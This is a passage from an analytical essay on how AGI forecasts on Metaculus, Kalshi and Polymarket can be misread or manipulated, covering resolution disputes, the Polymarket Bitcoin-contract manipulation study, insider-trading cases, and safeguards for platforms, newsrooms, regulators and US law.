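In October 2026 the two Metaculus medians were 38 months apart. The later date depends on the requirement that takes AI longest to meet. Longterm Wiki, discussing models such as GPT-4o and o3, said AI was furthest behind in robotics and coding. AI has since become very good at coding, so the requirement to build a model car probably explains much of the remaining gap. A system that can't build one could still automate research or break into computer networks, so the later date is the wrong one for officials worried about those dangers. Longterm Wiki also warns that a system could pass every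 test and still lack the independence to replace human workers.

Extra requirements can delay the date even when none is especially hard. If a system has a 50% chance of meeting each of two independent requirements by 2030, it has a 25% chance of meeting both by then. Progress on one AI skill usually comes with progress on others, so the real effect is smaller, but an added requirement can never bring the date forward.

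The two questions also differ in how much opinion appears to be changing. In late October 2025 the median date was October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stronger one. Over the following year the first moved about six weeks earlier and the second more than two and a half years earlier. A writer could honestly report that expectations had barely changed or that they had changed dramatically, depending on which question they cited.

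Forecasters on a third Metaculus question expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after the first weakly general system. Adding 28 months to the median date for the weakly general system gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system on the stronger question. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But combining dates from these questions as if "AGI" meant the same thing in each would be a mistake.

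### A forecast of what OpenAI will say

Kalshi's traders gave a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030. This doesn't support the even odds that Metaculus forecasters gave of a general AI system by April 2030, because an announcement and a working system are different events. OpenAI could announce AGI without a system that would pass the Metaculus tests, another company could build one first, or OpenAI could build one and not announce it.

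Suppose there is a 30% chance that OpenAI builds AGI by the deadline. Suppose also that the chance it announces AGI is 80% if it has built it and 20% if it has not. The right price for a contract on the announcement is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If traders come to believe that OpenAI is keener on publicity and raise the 20% to 30%, the price should rise to 45%. A reader who treats the price as the chance of AGI would wrongly think that AGI had become more likely.

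The announcement also matters on Metaculus, where people forecast the date on which a qualifying system is publicly announced. A company that has such a system can delay that date by keeping the system secret.

### Who decides what happened

Polymarket has a contract on whether OpenAI will announce before 2027 that it has achieved AGI, which traders priced at 12% in early June 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* describes the resolution as relying on multiple sources with no tie-break, so if news reports disagree about whether an ambiguous statement counts, the rules don't specify which report to follow.

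Disputes go to UMA, a blockchain system for deciding outcomes. An approved user proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody puts up money to challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those who hold more tokens have more influence. UMA rewards voters who side with the majority. As with reciprocal scoring, a voter's safest answer is therefore the one they expect others to give, which may not be true.

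A large token holder could also own shares in the market she is voting on. Only $78,000 was traded on the OpenAI contract, so her winnings there probably wouldn't cover the cost of buying enough tokens to control the vote. But the same tokens let her vote on much larger markets, so she may already own them for other reasons.

Other AI markets depend on a single leaderboard. Orrery's *Will OpenAI be the second-best AI Agent Lab* covers a Polymarket contract for the end of October 2026 that used Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by people's votes between pairs of answers from different models. Orrery listed $686 of liquidity for the contract and warned that prices are unreliable in a market with less than $1,000.

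In a market on how AI models will rank on the last day of the month, somebody could move the price with a small trade or change the ranking itself. A company can release a strong model just before the deadline or hold one back, and a group of users could try to recognise a model's answers and vote for them. That day's ranking decides the bet, even if it changes back a day later.

### Moving the number that settles a bet

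In September 2024 Polymarket listed a market on whether Kamala Harris would be the favourite in its own presidential market. Some traders bought large numbers of Harris shares in the presidential market, apparently to win the smaller bet, but failed to put her ahead.

The tactic can make sense even though the presidential market was very large. One of Tsang and Yang's estimates for that autumn is that each million dollars of net buying was associated with a rise of 0.04 in the log-odds of the price. Moving the price from 49% to 51% is a rise of 0.08 in log-odds, so it would have taken about $2 million of net buying. The buyer would have received about 4 million shares at an average of 50 cents. If the true chance was 49%, she would have expected to lose one cent per share, or about $40,000. She could still profit overall if she stood to win more than that on the smaller market.

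Polymarket later created a much larger opportunity of this kind. On 12 February 2026 it launched a contract that paid a dollar if the price of Bitcoin was no lower after five minutes than at the start. The contract settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Someone who held the contract could therefore profit by trading Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds.

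Dai and colleagues found signs that people pushed the Bitcoin price to win bets on Polymarket. In the median five-minute period, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the contract launched, net buying or selling on Binance in the final ten seconds of each period was about 50% larger than before. When the contract was priced near even, and a push was most likely to decide the bet, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in other periods. The Bitcoin price move then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter after the near-even periods and a tenth after the others, whereas a move caused by real news should have been more lasting.

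The researchers classified about 1,600 periods with unusually heavy last-second trading as manipulated. When this trading went against a side with a market probability of 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. Heavy trading moves the Bitcoin price whatever the motive, so some of these extra losses would have occurred even if nobody had meant to manipulate anything.

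Dai and colleagues identified 821 wallets, out of about 243,000, as manipulators. Over two months, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even the rest of the time, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers chose the wallets by their profits, so they can't show what the owners intended. The blockchain records only the Polymarket trades, so it doesn't show whether the same people traded Bitcoin on Binance.

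Dai and colleagues reject one innocent explanation, that market makers were trading Bitcoin to offset the risk on contracts they had sold, because market makers would normally build up such a position gradually, not in one burst at the end. Some of the upsets also happened when one side was almost certain to win, and market makers would have had little risk left to offset by then.

On 14 August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported the findings, Polymarket began settling the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds. A push lasting ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect, and the unusual trading largely disappeared. Over 79 days before the change, 921 wallets made $7.4 million in the manipulated periods. Over 79 days afterwards, they made $8,000.

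The fall in profits is weak evidence on its own, because traders selected for past winnings will usually do worse later even if they were only lucky. The change in Bitcoin trading is more convincing. It began with the five-minute contract and faded when Polymarket made a last-second push less useful. On the fifteen-minute contract, where a late push is less likely to decide the result, the increase was only about 7%, and the researchers found no reversal. Together these patterns make widespread manipulation very likely, though they can't prove any one trader's motive.

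AGI questions are not vulnerable in quite this way, because a ten-second trade cannot produce a system that meets the criteria. The closest AI equivalents are bets on which company will top a leaderboard on a certain date, because a temporary change can decide them. A bet on where Metaculus's AGI date will stand at midnight would be even more vulnerable. By the rough estimates for October 2026, a bettor with 20 new accounts could have moved that date about 17 months earlier, then deleted the accounts' forecasts after collecting her winnings. As with Bitcoin, an average over several months would have been much harder to control.

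### Trading on company secrets

Employees of AI companies often know release dates and test results before the public does. In February 2026 OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The data firm Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspicious bets on OpenAI-related events.

The flags don't establish that 60 insiders were trading. One person can own several wallets, and a newcomer can place one large bet and win by luck. To judge how unusual these wins were, investigators would need to know how many similar bets lost.

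In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million, using an internal data tool that carried a confidentiality notice. The bets concerned Google's search rankings, not AI. No court has yet tested the allegations at trial.

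On 2 September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), quoting Wired, says they did not outright deny that he made money from internal information. They argued that the bets were gambling and not financial contracts under US commodities law, that the United States had no authority over a foreigner using a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have announced a ruling on the motion. Another case may help settle the law. Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026) reports that a judge was considering in October whether a soldier's bet on the removal of Venezuela's president was insider trading.

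If the allegations are true, Spagnuolo's trades pushed prices towards the truth. Fortune (2026) reports that he bet that the singer d4vd would be Google's most searched person of the year when Polymarket's price implied almost no chance. He also bet against Donald Trump and Pope Leo XIV when their prices were high. D4vd came first, so the price would have informed readers better if it had moved further in the direction of Spagnuolo's bets.

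Similar trades could help an official who wants to know when a model will be released, but only to a limited extent, because insiders have reasons to hide what they know. They may buy slowly to keep the price favourable, and stop well before it fully reflects their information.

Insider trading can also make later manipulation easier. Ordinary traders who fear losing to a company's staff may withdraw their offers, and well-publicised cases make it more plausible that a large, unexplained buyer is an insider.

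### Traders who can decide the outcome

Some employees can influence a release date as well as predict it. Suppose a manager at an AI company spends $30,000 on 100,000 "no" shares, at 30 cents each, in a market on whether a model will come out by 30 June. If the release slips to 1 July, she collects $100,000. She could try to delay it by asking for one more round of tests, and colleagues might have no reason to suspect her. The market price after her trade would then look well informed, even though it reflected her bet rather than the state of the technology.

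A manager who holds "yes" shares could do more damage, because she would profit from an on-time release even if the model needed more safety testing. No one at an AI company is publicly known to have delayed or rushed a release to win such a bet. But the manager would keep the winnings, while the company would bear most of the cost of a delay or a bad release.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a simple case with two people, Alice and Bob. Each has some private information and casts one vote, yes or no. A share pays a dollar if both vote yes, 50 cents if they disagree and nothing if both vote no. Alice trades first, from a starting price of 50 cents. Bob may or may not trade after her, and then both vote.

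Suppose they trade under a quadratic scoring rule of size $100, and Alice raises the price to 75%. She will now vote yes whatever her private information, because that always makes her bet worth more. If Bob trades, he has two good options:

- He can raise the price to 100% and vote yes. The share pays a dollar, and he earns 100 × (1 − 0.75)², or $6.25.
- He can lower the price to 50% and vote no. The share pays 50 cents, and he earns 100 × (0.75 − 0.5)², which is also $6.25.

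At any price between 50% and 75%, Bob earns more by voting yes. Above 75%, he earns more by betting against Alice and voting no. She therefore stops at 75%, the highest price at which he will still vote yes. If he does, she earns $18.75 and he earns $6.25. They have colluded without communicating, and Bob has ignored his private information.

Once Bob has traded, the price is 100% and matches the outcome. Someone checking the market's record would find no error, even though the price was right only because the two traders had made it right. The 75% price before Bob trades is also almost uninformative, because it shows which way Alice expected Bob to lean but not how confident she was.

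Alice's price becomes an honest estimate of the outcome if Bob is unlikely enough to trade. Chakraborty and Das assume that if he doesn't trade, he votes according to his private information, so Alice has to forecast his vote. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's information favours yes, she sets an honest price only when the chance that he won't trade is above about 95%. A ban on insider trading that many employees ignored might therefore do little to make such a price informative.

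Release decisions at AI companies usually involve more than the two people in Chakraborty and Das's model, Alice and Bob, and few of those involved can switch sides as freely. The model fits best where a small team controls a date or the wording of an announcement. Chakraborty and Das set aside large elections because the model fits badly when thousands of people each have a little influence.

Expert panels can create a similar conflict of interest when the forecasters also decide how a question resolves. LEAP's organisers plan to resolve some questions that lack good data by asking the panel for the answer. An expert who predicted in 2025 that progress would be rapid by 2030 can then help to make her prediction count as correct by reporting rapid progress. One expert among hundreds will hardly change the result, but the more experts who stand to win accuracy prizes from the same answer,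 the more they could gain by reporting outcomes that match their earlier forecasts.

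## Safeguards for those who run, cite or act on forecasts

A safeguard against one kind of manipulation may not work against another. Identity checks, for example, make it hard for one person to open 20 accounts, but not to recruit 20 real people. Safeguards also cost money, reduce accuracy or drive away participants, and researchers have tested few of them directly. The best evidence is for averaging, because suspicious trading in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts largely disappeared after the platform began settling them on a 60-second average. The case for most other safeguards rests on arithmetic, comparisons between platforms or experiments designed for other purposes.

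### Paying for a deeper market

A sponsor can make a market's price more expensive to manipulate by paying for a larger market maker. Suppose the market maker uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with the liquidity parameter, b, set at $10,000. Someone who pushes the price from 20% to 40% must tie up about $2,900 and will lose about $900 on average if 20% was the right probability. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most about $6,900. It will usually lose most of that, because traders move the price close to 0 or 100% once the outcome becomes clear. Open Philanthropy's grant to the LEAP expert panel would have covered the maximum loss on about 150 such markets.

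The subsidy also rewards traders who reverse the manipulation. A trader who moves the price back from 40% to 20% expects to gain the $900 that the manipulator loses, which may be worth her time if the question resolves within months.

It probably isn't worth her time if the question is about AGI, because she would have to tie up about $6,900 for years to earn it. The sponsor would have to pay interest on traders' stakes as well, or replace the question with shorter ones, such as whether a system will pass a particular test by the end of next year.

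How traders would respond to a subsidy is less certain. Rasooly and Rozzi found that busier markets recovered faster, but they did not choose which markets were busy, so the activity may not have caused the faster recovery. An expected loss of $900 also won't deter a company that stands to gain $10,000 from the false price.

### Limits on stakes and accounts

Some markets cap how much each person can stake. Vincent argues in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that a $500 cap, academic management and a narrow range of contracts made it irrational to manipulate the Iowa Electronic Markets, and that Kalshi and Polymarket gave up these protections to grow. But Iowa's traders also had frequent polls and a fixed election day, so we can't tell from the market's good record how much the cap contributed.

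Caps also restrain honest traders. Under a $500 cap, one person could push the price in the subsidised market above from 20% to only about 24%. Six accounts could still push it to 40%, and it would take 14 honest traders to bring it back to 20%, because "no" shares are more expensive than "yes" shares when an event is unlikely. A cap could therefore make it easier to exaggerate the risk of an AI catastrophe than to correct the exaggeration. A $500 cap hardly restrains anyone in a market so thin that $100 moves the price by five cents.

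Caps also depend on each person having only one account. Vincent reports that Kalshi checks every user's identity, while Polymarket does little checking outside the US. He thinks such checks will never be enough, and notes that the soldier charged over his bets on Venezuela had disguised his location.

Identity checks would be more useful on Metaculus, where 20 new accounts could have moved the AGI date by nearly 17 months in October 2026. The site could let anyone forecast but count only verified accounts in the date it displays. It would have to pay for the checks and would lose some volunteers who value their privacy. Identity checks would not stop a campaigner with 20 real supporters, so the site would also need to look for groups of newcomers who arrive suddenly and make similar forecasts.

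A waiting period is a cheaper safeguard. If new accounts did not count for their first 30 days, nobody could open them to influence a vote next week. But a manipulator could still prepare accounts months ahead, using AI forecasting programs to give each one a plausible history for about $15.

### Safer ways to combine forecasts

Metaculus could also reduce the influence of late accounts by changing its formula. It could count only forecasts from the past six months and weight them equally, since weighting all forecasts equally would give outdated ones too much influence. If 300 people had forecast in that time, 20 false accounts would have moved the date by about four months.

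A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. If 100 honest people forecast 10% and five false accounts enter 99.9%, trimming the top and bottom tenth keeps the mean at 10%, while an ordinary mean would rise. With 20 false accounts, trimming can't remove them all, and the trimmed mean rises to 17.5%. Trimming also discards forecasts from sincere people who have noticed a danger that others have missed, which matters most for questions about catastrophe.

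Sites can hide the aggregate so that forecasters don't copy a manipulated number. Metaculus does this only when a question first opens. On older questions, it could ask each new visitor to enter a date before seeing everyone else's, and publish a separate median of these first answers. Forecasters would make their first estimate without a useful source of information, but they could update it later. The evidence is indirect. False prices lasted longer when traders relied on the price in both Smart and colleagues' simulation and Rasooly and Rozzi's model.

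Averaging over time works well against brief pushes. If someone raises a price by five points for one day, the 30-day average rises by less than 0.2 points. But Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes kept most of their effect for a month. If a five-point push on the first day faded that slowly, it would raise the monthly average by 3.5 to 4 points. A monthly average is also slow to reflect real news. If a breakthrough takes the price from 30% to 50% overnight, the average takes 15 days to reach 40%.

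### Showing how easy a price is to move

Platforms could tell readers how much money it would take to move each price. The blogger whirligigbear (2026), in *Don't just put the chart on the screen*, suggests totalling all offers within five cents of the current price every hour for 24 hours and publishing the average. A manipulator could fake a single snapshot by posting large offers and cancelling them a minute later. To fake a daily average, she would have to leave the offers open for hours, and somebody might accept them.

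A platform could also publish the share of a market held by its largest traders. Kalshi knows who its customers are, so it could calculate the figure more accurately than anyone can from Polymarket's anonymous wallets, and publish it without naming anyone.

These figures would take little work to produce. The main danger is that they could make readers more suspicious, and suspicion led managers in Choo and colleagues' experiment to ignore accurate prices. A specific statement, such as "$900 would move this price by ten points", might do less harm than a general warning about manipulation, because readers could see that other markets are much harder to manipulate. However, nobody has shown that readers would use this information well.

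### Keeping bettors away from the result

In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. According to Vincent, more than $14 million was at stake on Polymarket over whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted. People who had bet "no" stood to lose unless Fabian changed his report. He received death threats, and somebody offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. More than 90% of the money came in after the missile landed, when people were betting on how a reporter would describe the strike.

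An AI question would create the same pressure if its resolution depended on one journalist's account or one laboratory's test. Question writers can reduce the pressure by naming several sources in advance and stating which one prevails if they disagree. For questions about leaderboards, they can use an average over several weeks instead of one day's ranking. A panel such as LEAP could ask a separate group to judge what happened, so that its experts don't decide whether their own forecasts were right. Extra sources make resolution slower and more expensive, and they can't help if the question is ambiguous.

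### Quoting a forecast

Newsrooms have started to write rules about prediction markets, but many of these rules concern betting by staff. ProPublica restricts its employees' bets on news events, and reports that NPR's editorial employees may not bet on anything the broadcaster might cover. Such rules stop journalists from profiting from their stories but don't help them decide which odds are worth reporting.

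An opinion piece in The Intercept (2026) goes furthest, arguing that editors should forbid reporters to cite the markets as valid forecasts. This would keep manipulated prices out of the news, but also accurate ones. Reporters would still need forecast dates and might rely more on company executives, who have a stake in the answer and whose forecasts nobody can trade against.

In a more practical checklist, the blogger Whirligigbear asks reporters to give the volume and depth, mention unusual contract terms, compare exchanges and investigate large accounts. The blogger applied it to a *Wall Street Journal* article on where the US might strike next, which showed Polymarket prices without the amount of money behind them. Traders had exchanged about $136,000 on the contract for a strike against Colombia since it opened, and the blogger thought a few thousand dollars could move its price temporarily.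 By mid-2026, traders had exchanged even less on whether OpenAI would announce AGI.

The number of recent forecasters matters more for a community forecast than the total number, because newer forecasts carry most of the weight. Metaculus could publish how many people entered or updated a forecast in the past month.

A writer can fit a forecast's most important details into two sentences, as in this example: "In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that somebody would announce a general AI system by March 2028, a 50% chance by November 2030 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The system would have to pass a long conversation test and two benchmarks, and assemble a model car." The shorter "experts predict AGI by 2030" is wrong about who made the forecast, what they forecast and how sure they were.

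CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) notes that polls often come with a margin of error, while a prediction market gives a single probability whose reasons nobody can audit. Nathaniel Rakich, a former editor at the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, told the magazine that people see a 70% chance and "round that up to a hundred". Reporters can add that an event with that chance fails to happen three times in ten.

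Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Comparison with Betfair showed that Intrade's prices were unusually steady in 2012 because each exchange had its own traders. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question is a weaker check, since its traders can look up the Metaculus date before they bet. The two questions must also use the same definitions, or a real difference between them may look like manipulation.

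Reporters should also ask who gains if readers believe the number. That includes their own employers, since Kalshi has deals with CNN, CNBC and the Associated Press, and Polymarket has one with Dow Jones, publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*. Vincent says the financial terms are opaque. In *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets*, Tofel compares these deals to news organisations sponsoring polls, and warns that a newsroom may neglect stories on rival platforms or promote weak ones on its partner's. Whirligigbear also discloses an interest, from trading on Kalshi and running a site that may earn referral fees from it.

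### Decisions that depend less on one number

An official who needs a forecast for an important decision can pay for a panel with fixed members, which nobody can flood with new accounts. At LEAP's rate of about $167 per expert per survey, surveying 100 experts monthly for a year would cost about $200,000, before staff costs. Members should declare their employers, shareholdings and campaign work. The organisers could then publish the median forecast with and without members who have a financial stake. If the two medians are close, the declared interests probably made little difference.

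Declarations of interest don't reveal beliefs that a whole field shares, and some employees will refuse to disclose what they own. An official who wants a stricter law should not choose the people whose forecasts will justify it.

Officials can also make manipulation less profitable by avoiding sharp thresholds. Suppose a regulator will audit a company if a forecast of some danger reaches 40%, and the company would pay $1 million to avoid the audit. Moving the forecast from 41% to 39% is then worth $1 million to the company. If the regulator instead audits at random, with a probability equal to the forecast, the same change is worth $20,000. Gradual responses suit inspections, staffing and budgets better than legislation, because a parliament can't partly pass a law.

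When a decision can't be made gradually, officials can work out how far the forecast would have to move to change their choice. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a laboratory for testing dangerous AI models now or in two years. Building now would cost an extra $10 million, and having no laboratory when a dangerous model arrived would cost $200 million. Building now makes sense if the chance of such a model within two years is above 5%. If one panel says 12% and another says 30%, the government should build now in either case, and a manipulator who moved either forecast by five points would not change that decision.

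This method takes few resources and doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation. But it relies on cost estimates, which interested parties can also distort. If some forecasts are above 5% and others are below it, the government has to find a better forecast or choose an option it can reverse. The UK health department took a similar approach when it tested its strategies against several AI scenarios.

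### Applying this to the EU's pooled forecasts

If the EU goes ahead with pooled company forecasts, the people who collect them should not also enforce the law. An independent body could hold the individual answers and send the AI Office only the median. It should also withhold the median when a firm joins or leaves, to avoid exposing that firm's answer.

The independent body could also check the companies' past forecasts. Twice a year, it might ask each firm five questions about when some measurable trend, such as computing capacity, will reach a given level. Once all the questions from two years had resolved, it would have 20 results per firm. Suppose an honest firm's forecasts are typically off by six months in either direction. If the errors are independent, the average of 20 would usually fall within about 1.3 months of zero, so a firm that always added three months to its forecasts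 would probably stand out.

The errors won't be fully independent, because one surprise in AI progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. The body should therefore compare each firm with the others. It could give the AI Office an overall accuracy score for each firm and keep the individual answers confidential. The audit can't show why a firm was late. It also wouldn't stop a firm from being accurate about next year's computing capacity but misleading about when its models will become dangerous.

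The AI Office could compare the companies' median forecast with that of an outside panel. At LEAP's rates, two surveys of 100 experts a year would cost about $33,000 in fees. If the companies expected a danger two years later than the panel did, the office would have reason to question them. It should not tie any new duty to the forecast. A late forecast doesn't postpone the precautions in the current Code, so a company has less to gain by misreporting.

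### US law on manipulation and insider trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US exchanges that offer event contracts, the legal name for the shares traded on prediction markets. Its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, bans deception in connection with these contracts, including misleading statements that affect prices. A companion rule bans price manipulation, but the agency generally has to prove that a trader intended to create an artificial price, which is difficult when the trader can say she was confident in her bet.

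*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that trading on secret information is generally unlawful when the trader obtains or uses it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source, but is not fraud in itself. An employee of an AI company who secretly bets on the company's release date may well break the ban on insider trading. If the company made the same bet, it would not be misusing anyone else's secret, but it could still face a manipulation case if it changed the date to win.

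Levin and colleagues distinguish this risk from the risk that a trader can influence the event. The CFTC has warned of the second risk in contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that platforms must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing such contracts. Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI carries a similar risk, although the CFTC's warning about individuals may not cover a company's announcement.

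Exchanges can set stricter rules than the law requires. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets after an exchange closed two cases against its own members over trading on non-public information, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The next month, Kalshi and Polymarket said they would ban trading on confidential information and stop political candidates from betting on their own races. Vincent notes that they acted only after members of Congress had introduced bills to restrict them. NHPR's *Covering the wild world of prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi imposed its first lifetime ban for insider trading around the start of September, on former congressman George Santos, and fined him more than $70,000.

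On 23 November the CFTC announced new reporting requirements for event contracts in which traders pay in advance the full amount they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, contracts will come under the reporting system for futures, and exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). The identity data should help investigators connect several accounts to one person.

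On 3 December the CFTC also proposed rules on exchanges' marketing and incentive programmes, with a 60-day comment period, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). Limits on incentives could reduce wash trading if they stopped platforms from rewarding people for trading volume alone. In August, KPMG (2026) expected that later rules might cover blockchain-based markets, where anonymous accounts are most common.

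Congress has concentrated on what people can bet on and who can bet. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, individual deaths, war and US military operations. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, reports that it is the first bill aimed at the prediction market industry to pass either chamber. Tupikova (2026), in *Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act on War and Death Contracts*, reports that the ban would apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC and that the bill now goes to the House. The ban could remove questions about AI in warfare or terrorism, but it probably wouldn't affect questions about when AGI will arrive.

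Another bill would ban members of Congress from betting on policy and elections (Revell, 2026, *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*). The ban would matter for AI forecasts because a legislator can influence both a bill and the price of a contract on whether it will pass.

Some campaigners want broader bans. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious wallets in Polymarket's military markets and concluded that only outright bans on the riskiest types of market would be enough. A ban prevents price manipulation but also removes the forecast, so it is easiest to justify where the forecast has little public value or the bets could lead to deaths.

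Courts have not settled which US authorities can make these rules. Vincent reports that by early April 2026, 14 of 16 preliminary rulings in state cases had gone against the platforms, while the CFTC was suing three states to stop them from enforcing their laws. The agency has since proposed rules that would codify its claim of exclusive authority, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Several European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, treat Polymarket as unlicensed gambling and have blocked or blacklisted it. Officials there may read about a price that few people in their own country can legally help correct by trading.

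### Why these laws don't cover Metaculus

The CFTC's powers depend on contracts. A Metaculus user buys nothing and has no counterparty, so she doesn't break trading law just by entering a forecast date she doesn't believe. The same is true of an expert who misleads a panel such as LEAP. Metaculus can delete the user's account or disqualify her from prizes, and the panel's organisers can stop inviting the expert.

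She would face more legal risk if she used the false date to make money elsewhere. If she bought AI shares, moved the Metaculus date with 20 fake accounts and sold the shares after newspapers reported the change, prosecutors could argue that the accounts were part of a securities fraud. But someone who only wants to influence a vote makes no trade, and most outside interests in AI forecasts are of this kind.

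Company policies could fill part of this gap. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) describes companies in many industries facing questions about their internal rules, because people now bet on details such as restaurant counts and package volumes. A rule that mentions only trading would not cover forecasts made without betting money. An AI company could require staff to disclose their employer whenever they publicly forecast its products or the arrival of AGI, and forbid them from coordinating their forecasts. Readers could then take the employees' interests into account and still benefit from what they know.

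### Whether checks drive away the best forecasters

The strongest practical objection to all these checks is that they may remove the people who make forecasts accurate. Vincent cites a study of 1.72 million accounts by researchers at London Business School and Yale, which found that 3% of traders bring most of the information into prices. A market could therefore become much less accurate after losing only a few of its users. In AI, the best-informed people often work for companies that would not want their names beside a forecast.

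Kalshi's growth shows that identity checks don't put off bettors in general. But almost 90% of its trading volume in 2025 was in sports, according to CJR, so its growth is only weak evidence that AI researchers would accept the same checks.

Operators can keep many of these people by verifying identities without publishing them. They can also apply the strictest checks only to large stakes and to the few questions that officials and journalists quote. Some of the traders who leave will be employees who had no right to use their information, and a company that wants officials to know its plans can tell them directly.

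This reply is weaker for a volunteer site, where forecasters have little reason to put up with inconvenience. Metaculus could measure how much participation and accuracy it would lose by requiring verified accounts on a random half of its new AI questions. It could soon compare how many people forecast on each half, and compare their accuracy once the questions resolved.
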